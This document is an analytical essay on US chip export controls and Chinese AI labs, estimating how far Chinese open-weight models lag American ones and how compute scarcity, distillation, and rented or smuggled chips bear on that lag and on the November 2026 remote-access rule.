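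The GitHub evidence is about copying projects, not inventing efficient methods, so it bears more on whether developers turned to open models, which Chinese policy had encouraged since at least 2015. In their methods section, Jin and colleagues call their evidence "descriptive and quasi-experimental", which is more cautious than their title. The results fit the idea that controls redirected Chinese research, but they can't separate the effect of the controls from that of other changes at the same time.

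### Companies that lost American supplies

Studies of individual companies can allow better comparisons. In discussing how Chinese firms adapted to the controls, Abiri cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no sign that the controls had harmed innovation. Abiri suggests that the controls made the affected companies more competitive.

The thirty companies, however, were suppliers in the United States and allied countries. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* compared companies that said the October 2022 controls had affected them with others that did not. Over two years, the affected group raised its research spending by 68% and the others by 27%. The affected companies sold chips and equipment for AI data centres, which were in rapidly growing demand. The study examines whether the controls hurt Nvidia and its peers, so it provides no evidence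 on whether scarcity made Chinese labs inventive.

The best evidence that controls can increase innovation in China is about an earlier rule, a 2007 US restriction on exports of goods that might help China's military. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compare Chinese importers of the 59 restricted product categories with importers of 18 others that officials had proposed restricting but removed after a review, before the rule came into force.

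The affected firms' imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell about 90% below their earlier average. Compared with the other firms, their research spending rose by 49% and their patent applications by 41%. The response was concentrated among firms that the state didn't own. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in related technologies.

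Officials considered military use, the size of US exports and whether buyers could get the products elsewhere, so the two groups of products weren't chosen at random. This is still much stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison. It is harder to apply to AI labs because they need chips for the research itself, whereas a factory that loses access to a component can still do research on a replacement.

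Studies of the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, have reached conflicting results. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) matched 182 listed Chinese firms with similar unlisted ones. Listing reduced both the number and the quality of a firm's patents, and the whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) found no increase in listed firms' research spending between 2015 and 2022. By contrast, *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* (Liu, Ruan and Zheng) found that research spending and patents increased among listed firms, their competitors and their Chinese suppliers.

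These studies use different firms, periods and measures. Losing a component also differs from losing American colleagues, which may explain part of the disagreement. Cao and colleagues found that firms that started with more patents suffered less, as one would expect if a company's own research capacity matters. DeepSeek's experienced engineers may therefore have coped with a shortage that a weaker lab could not have handled.

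A comparable study of AI labs might soon be possible. Tao (2026) reports in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* that the US Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November 2026 on remote access to advanced chips in third countries. Chinese labs that rented many chips abroad will lose more than those that rented few. If scarcity drives efficiency research, the labs that lose more should increase that research more. Even this comparison would be rough, because there are few large labs and many of them read one another's papers.

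### Other reasons to save compute

Lack of money could have the same effect as lack of chips. Private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, according to Abiri. At $30,000 a chip, the Chinese total would have bought at most 310,000 H100s. Mistral, a French start-up that faced no export controls, released a mixture-of-experts model in December 2023, a month before DeepSeek published its own version. Chinese start-ups might well have done the same even with unrestricted access to Nvidia chips.

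This explanation works less well for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which can finance chips from their other businesses. DeepSeek's case is less clear. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the problem, but the company raised 50 billion yuan, about $7 billion, in its first outside funding round in May 2026. Liang provided 40% of it, according to The Lowdown's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*.

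Competition on price gives every company a reason to cut the cost of inference. DeepSeek released V2, which used latent attention, in May 2024 and charged so little for it that Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance cut their prices too. Latent attention came before this price war, so the price war can't explain it. The price war is a better explanation for the later work on smaller caches and sparse attention.

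DeepSeek's engineering habits also predate the chip shortage. High-Flyer's choice of cheaper A100s in 2021 is hard to explain by export controls, but it makes sense for a trading firm whose engineers were used to getting the most from their hardware. That experience may explain why DeepSeek did more low-level work than other Chinese labs under the same controls. It doesn't explain why almost all Chinese labs are now interested in efficiency.

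How much labs publish affects how inventive they look to outsiders. If Chinese and American labs each found ten efficient methods, and the Chinese labs published eight and the American labs two, the Chinese labs would seem four times as inventive. Nobody knows the real numbers, because the American labs keep most of their methods private. Comparisons based on papers are therefore unreliable, including any that find no Chinese advantage.

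Scarcity probably strengthened some of these motives. A lab with little money has more reason to economise if chips are expensive on the black market, and a lab with good systems engineers will give them different problems to solve if its chips have slow links. The available evidence isn't enough to estimate reliably how much each cause contributed.

### Redirected research and better-off labs

Scarcity quite likely redirected some research. DeepSeek would have had less reason to write some of its H800 software if it had owned H100s, and without the shortage Chinese labs would have spent less effort making their models run on Huawei chips. Scarcity is a much weaker explanation for mixture of experts, latent attention and 8-bit training, which any lab would want.

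Working around a hardware limit can also use up compute. V3's communication software reserved part of every chip, which was equivalent to having about 310 of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s do nothing but move data. H100s would have needed some of this work too, but probably less.

Suppose that without controls DeepSeek could have bought twice as many equally good chips. The shortage would then have left it better off only if it led to methods that DeepSeek would otherwise have missed and that more than doubled its efficiency. DualPipe raises efficiency at most about 1.7-fold. Some of that gain only makes up for slow links, and DeepSeek might have developed DualPipe anyway.

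Chinese companies still expect to lose from tighter controls. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans after the November 2026 rule.

China's chipmakers, by contrast, gain customers when Nvidia can't sell. The research consultancy TrendForce expects domestic companies to supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) say that tighter controls reduce access to chips in the short term but give Beijing more reason to speed up domestic chip development. The large rise in patents among Chinese suppliers after 2007 is consistent with this view. In the leaked transcript, Liang reportedly expects Huawei to make it possible to do without Nvidia within a year. If he is right, then after several years of shortage,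 AI labs could eventually benefit from chips that the controls helped bring about.

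## How far behind Chinese labs are, and what explains it

On most measures, Chinese labs trail the best American models by a few months, although they have far fewer chips. The lag is how long the follower takes to match a level of capability after the leader reaches it. If ideas spread instantly, a follower with one-eighth of the leader's compute and no other help would lag by about ten months. Chinese labs seem to do better than that, but how much better depends on the measure.

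### What the measures compare

Most measures of China's lag compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, which are available only through the developer. This is a rough proxy for the gap between China and the United States, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. It leaves out closed Chinese models, such as ByteDance's Doubao Pro, so it may overstate the lag.

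Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how far open models lag closed ones on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The lag is the number of days between an open model's release and the earlier day when a publicly available closed model first scored as high. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out in the 29 days since. R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, and Kimi K3 was 95.

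The lag therefore depends on when it is measured. If a lab releases a major model every six months, and each is three months behind when it appears, the lab is nine months behind just before its next release and six months behind on average. The lag for Chinese labs as a group stays lower because they release their models at different times.

A company with plenty of chips can still have a long lag. Amazon is one of the largest owners of AI chips, but Ergo, the model it released on 1 December, was 175 days behind, even though it was the best American open-weight model. Ergo uses 55 billion parameters per token, about half as many as Kimi K3, so Amazon may have used only a small part of its compute on it.

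Two other broad measures put the lag at about four months. On Epoch AI's index of general capabilities, the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026, a gap in score similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. Closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. Mozilla also estimates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months, which would be surprising given how much less compute their developers have.

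The lag is longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. A model that far behind can still be dangerous. In a test described in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security patches that hadn't yet reached users.

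In the essay Huxiu published in May 2026, Azhar and Petrovic estimate that Chinese models in general are six to eight months behind. They cite DeepSeek's own estimate of three to six months and an eight-month estimate from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The measured lag also depends on the kind of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 tests, puts open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can raise a model's score on a public test by training it on the questions, or on similar ones, without improving it as much at other work. Epoch AI warns that models trained by distillation may be especially prone to this. If the private tests are the better guide, the lag is close to what the shortage of compute alone would produce.

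Estimates of the trend also disagree. The analysis of 17 tests found the smallest gap around the release of R1 in January 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* found the largest gap, nearly ten months, just a month earlier, when V3 was released. It found the smallest, 2.2 months, at the release of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 2026, which the first analysis may predate. V3 and R1 share a base model. A change in later training seems to have more than halved the measured lag within a month, so a trend based on a few releases can easily mislead.

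All these figures leave out models that American labs have built but not released. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If the leader releases its model three months after finishing it and the follower waits only one month, a three-month lag between releases means the follower finished its model five months after the leader.

A measure that counts only publicly available models would ignore Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and could make Z.ai's lag look shorter than it was. Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, and Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind within five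 months of Mythos Preview's announcement.

### The lag that a compute gap alone would produce

Suppose both labs get every new method at once, and the leader has R times as much compute. If the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the leader was at the follower's present level when g^lag = R. The lag in years is therefore

lag = ln(R) / ln(g)

The follower's own growth rate only affects whether R rises or falls.

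For lab A's eight-fold advantage, suppose that the compute used for leading models grows 4.1-fold a year and methods improve three-fold. Then g is 4.1 × 3 = 12.3, and

lag = ln(8) / ln(12.3) = 2.08 / 2.51 = 0.83 years

or about ten months. If methods didn't improve at all, the lag would be 18 months. Shared ideas leave the compute ratio at eight, but they shorten the lag because the follower passes the leader's old results sooner.

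The rate of 4.1 is an older estimate for single training runs. Bogaart and colleagues report that additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, g is 7.5 and the expected lag is just over 12 months. Training runs can grow faster than capacity for a while if labs use a larger share of their chips for each run, so the right rate may lie between the two.

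When the measured lag is shorter than the expected one, something has helped the follower as much as extra compute would have. The help is worth a factor of R / g^lag:

| Measured lag | Source | Factor to explain if g = 12.3 | If g = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Raschka | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| 4 months | Epoch AI, general index | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| 7 months | Barry, cybersecurity, upper end | 1.9 | 2.5 |
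| 9 months | *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Azhar and Petrovic's claim that Chinese labs get four to seven times as much out of each unit of compute is at the top of this range or above it. The difference comes mostly from their expectation that China would be at least two years behind, which assumes that training efficiency stays roughly constant over time. By their count, China's compute at the end of 2025 matched America's two years earlier. If America had eight times as much compute as China at the end of 2025, American compute grew about 2.8-fold a year. If methods never improved, a lag of six to eight months would then imply that Chinese labs were four to five times as efficient, close to the lower end of the claim. If methods improve three-fold a year for everyone, that shared progress explains part of the apparent advantage and leaves a factor of 1.9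 to 2.7.

Azhar and Petrovic also exclude half of China's compute because it serves users, which pushes the lag they expect further beyond two years. But OpenAI used about half of its own compute to serve users in 2025, so the deduction should apply to both countries.

The ratio of eight is the least certain number in the calculation. It compares countries, but individual labs train the models, and Azhar and Petrovic note that China's compute is split among many developers while five companies dominate training in the United States. Forethought estimates a ratio of 3.5 between a leading American lab and its Chinese counterpart, which implies a lag of six to seven and a half months. With that ratio, a three-month lag leaves a factor of only about two to explain, and a seven-month lag leaves almost nothing. A ratio of 20, which is within the range that Alibaba's Lin Junyang gave, implies a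 lag of 14 to 18 months, and a three-month lag would leave a factor of 11 or 12.

Ideas also take time to spread. If the follower gets each method six months late, the expected lag rises from 10 months to about 12.5, and the factors in the table rise by 70%. Secrecy should have put Chinese labs further behind than the formula predicts, so the calculation favors the view that compute determines how far behind they are.

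The formula can be checked against changes over time. Azhar and Petrovic estimate that the United States had three times China's compute in 2023 and nearly eight times by the start of 2026. At g = 12.3, the expected lag should have grown from five months to ten. Neither Raschka's dates nor Epoch AI's index shows the lag doubling. In April 2026, Epoch AI tentatively offered a simpler explanation, that the lag had not changed much because the compute gap had not. It also quoted Tang Jie of Zhipu, who thought the capability gap might be widening. If Azhar and Petrovic are right about compute, something has helped Chinese labs more in 2026 than it did in 2023.

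### Distillation

Anthropic's explanations for why Chinese models are so close behind include talent, distillation, and rented and smuggled chips. Talent is hard to measure, but there are rough figures for the others.

Distillation lets a follower learn from a finished model's behavior, which even a detailed paper can't fully describe. DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on R1's outputs. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 73% on the AIME mathematics competition, compared with R1's 80%. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 56%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29%. From such results, Epoch AI infers that distillation can improve performance as much as a severalfold increase in pretraining compute on a test of graduate-level science, and as much as at least a hundredfold increase on a set of mathematics problems.

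The savings look smaller on a wider range of tasks. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth as many training tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5's only 56% of the time. Epoch AI bases its low-confidence guess of a several-fold saving on these broader results. A saving of that size would be enough to explain the whole factor of two to five.

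Distilling another lab's model takes little data. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from its exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, 330 times as many as MiniMax may have collected. Azhar and Petrovic put the price of output from Claude Opus 4.6 at 28 times DeepSeek's $0.87 per million tokens, or about $24. At Claude's price, 100 billion tokens would cost about $2.4 million, less than 2% of what MiniMax spent on research compute in a year.

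How much Chinese labs have extracted from US models is disputed. In September 2026, an advisory from US security agencies accused six companies of extracting "capabilities worth billions", allegedly by buying subscriptions in bulk, according to Osmonbekov. China's foreign ministry rejected the accusations and attributed the country's AI progress to self-reliance. That same month, Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, and OpenAI said that users connected with Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). At an assumed 4,000 tokens each, 23 million exchanges would come to 92 billion tokens, about as many as MiniMax may have collected.

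Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and the US government wants support for its restrictions. Reports from people close to the Chinese labs are harder to dismiss. One person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the safeguards against distillation had slowed the company's work, which suggests the company relied on it, and that the latest models from Google and Meta were attractive substitutes. But the source is anonymous, and neither Moonshot nor the two American companies immediately responded to Reuters.

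Distillation can also help explain why the lag is longer in cybersecurity. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, and closed models often refuse to help with attacks, so a follower can collect fewer useful answers in this field than in ordinary programming. Differences between the tests used in the two fields could produce the same pattern, so it only suggests that distillation plays a part.

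A follower can't distil a model until it exists, and distilling it takes time. Moonshot had at most 64 days to learn from Fable 5.1's outputs before it released K3.1 Pro. A new training run takes about three months, so Moonshot probably started from a model it had already pretrained and could have used the outputs only in later stages of training. A lab that distils still needs large-scale reinforcement learning, so it has to build practice tasks and have the compute to run them.

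Good results on public tests could also explain part of the factor, since the four-month difference between public and private tests is worth roughly a factor of two. If distillation's other effects are worth another factor of two, together they explain nearly all of the factor that remains under Raschka's three-month lag. The available figures can therefore be explained without assuming that Chinese methods are better than American ones, though they could be.

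### Rented and smuggled chips

Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or smuggle into China can explain a short lag only if the compute ratio leaves them out. Azhar and Petrovic's eight-fold ratio seems to include data centres in Malaysia and Singapore, so rented chips can't also explain the factor that remains. On ChinaTalk's numbers, Chinese companies have 2.8 million H100-equivalents with rented and smuggled chips and about 1.4 million without them. Counting only the chips they own legally would therefore double the ratio and make the companies look twice as efficient as they are.

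Rented and smuggled chips matter more for training than their share of the total suggests. ChinaTalk's estimates imply that Chinese companies have about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, excluding Chinese-made chips and the H20, of which a million are rented and 450,000 smuggled. Roughly 85% of the chips best suited to large training runs would then be either smuggled past the export controls or rented on someone else's premises. The estimate of smuggled chips is especially uncertain.

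Moonshot rents compute abroad to train its models, Constantin reports, although ChinaTalk doubted that rented chips abroad were much use for training. Larger companies use foreign data centres too. According to a New York Times report summarised in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

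The lag formula gives a rough estimate of how much losing these chips would add to the lag. If the eight-fold ratio applied to the 1.7 million training chips, losing the rented million would raise the ratio to about 19. The expected lag would grow from 10 months to 14 at g = 12.3, or from 12 months to nearly 18 at g = 7.5. Losing the smuggled chips instead would add only one or two months. Even a large loss of chips produces a fairly modest delay because the lag grows with the logarithm of the ratio, so each doubling of the ratio adds three to four months.

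Enforcement against smuggling is also a political issue. House Democrats have asked for records on how officials handled an investigation in Singapore that involves Nvidia and diverted chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Stricter enforcement would stop new deliveries, but the chips already in China would keep working for years.

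### The rule of 19 November 2026

Rented chips are easier for the US government to regulate, because the data centres' owners want to keep buying from Nvidia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Its stated aim is to stop companies from China and other countries of concern from training advanced models on American chips abroad.

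An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in those countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a total processing performance of 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. The wording suggests that it applies to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined.

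DeepSeek-V3's training took 2.8 million chip-hours, which would take 760 H100s about five months. V4-Pro needed three times as much compute, which would take them about 15 months. The 760-H100 limit is also below the 1,000 H100s that Barnett projects for the median innovation in 2028. A lab could still run many smaller experiments at separate sites, but it can't link the sites into one large machine, because the rule adds up the compute of linked data centres that work as a unit.

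The rule also covers data centres that change customers after the chips arrive. It exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. A second part requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. These licences aren't required if the buyer is an American company and the supplier meets reporting requirements.

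Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", so the immediate threat is to their supply of new chips. The rule therefore had little time to affect any model before December. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which still led the open-weight models on 3 December, came out two weeks before the rule took effect.

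Data centre operators in Asia are already approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand, the Business Times reports. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19, though rental prices can fall for many reasons. If Chinese customers are leaving, the chips will go to others, including American labs. The rule could then widen the compute gap by giving American labs more compute as well as leaving Chinese labs with less.

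### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

The first reported delays came from the crackdown on distillation. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November 2026 but did not. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. GLM-5.5 is about four times the size of Z.ai's existing model, and an increase that large can delay a project on its own.

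Moonshot is more exposed to the rule because it rents compute. People familiar with the company said its usual six months between major releases could stretch to a year or more if it lost all access to compute abroad, which would put Kimi K4 around mid-2027. One would expect the time between releases to double if Moonshot lost half of its training compute and had to do the same work with the rest. Constantin reports that the company is looking for more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Tencent and Alibaba have also warned that the rule could delay or reduce their expansion.

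If each Moonshot model were three months behind when it came out, releasing them 12 months apart would leave the company nine months behind on average, instead of six. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a similar figure of up to nine months for Chinese models in general. On Raschka's measure, K3.1 Pro would be ten months behind at the start of July 2027 if no better open-weight model appeared before then, but DeepSeek, Alibaba or another lab will probably release one.

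Z.ai's response so far is GLM-5.4, which it says performs like a model about three to four times as large. If that is true, better design has made up for some of the delay. At g between 7.5 and 12.3, a four-month slip puts a lab behind schedule by a factor of 2 to 2.3 in effective compute, so the claimed gain is roughly the size needed to offset it. But Z.ai compares parameter counts, not compute, and has published little evidence for the claim. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 four days after the rule took effect, so it must have designed the model earlier and not in response to the rule itself.

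Late 2026 is a poor test of whether compute decides how far behind Chinese labs are, because access to compute and to American models' outputs is shrinking at the same time. If the labs fall further behind in 2027, supporters of the controls will credit the rule, but the loss of some of those outputs could also explain it. Critics will credit Chinese ingenuity if the lag stays short, though data centres may have obtained licences and labs may have distilled models from Google and Meta instead. Nvidia also stopped shipping H200s to China after October, which further reduces the supply of chips.

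The timing helps somewhat to separate the two causes, because the delay to GLM-5.5 began before the rule could have had much effect. Comparing the two labs may help more. Z.ai has partly opened a data centre of its own that runs on Chinese chips, so it should depend less on compute abroad than Moonshot does, while the safeguards against distillation affect both. If Moonshot's releases slow much more than Z.ai's after February 2027, the loss of rented chips is the more likely cause. If both slow equally, the safeguards against distillation probably mattered more. The comparison would not be conclusive, because Z.ai's Chinese chips could also cause delays.
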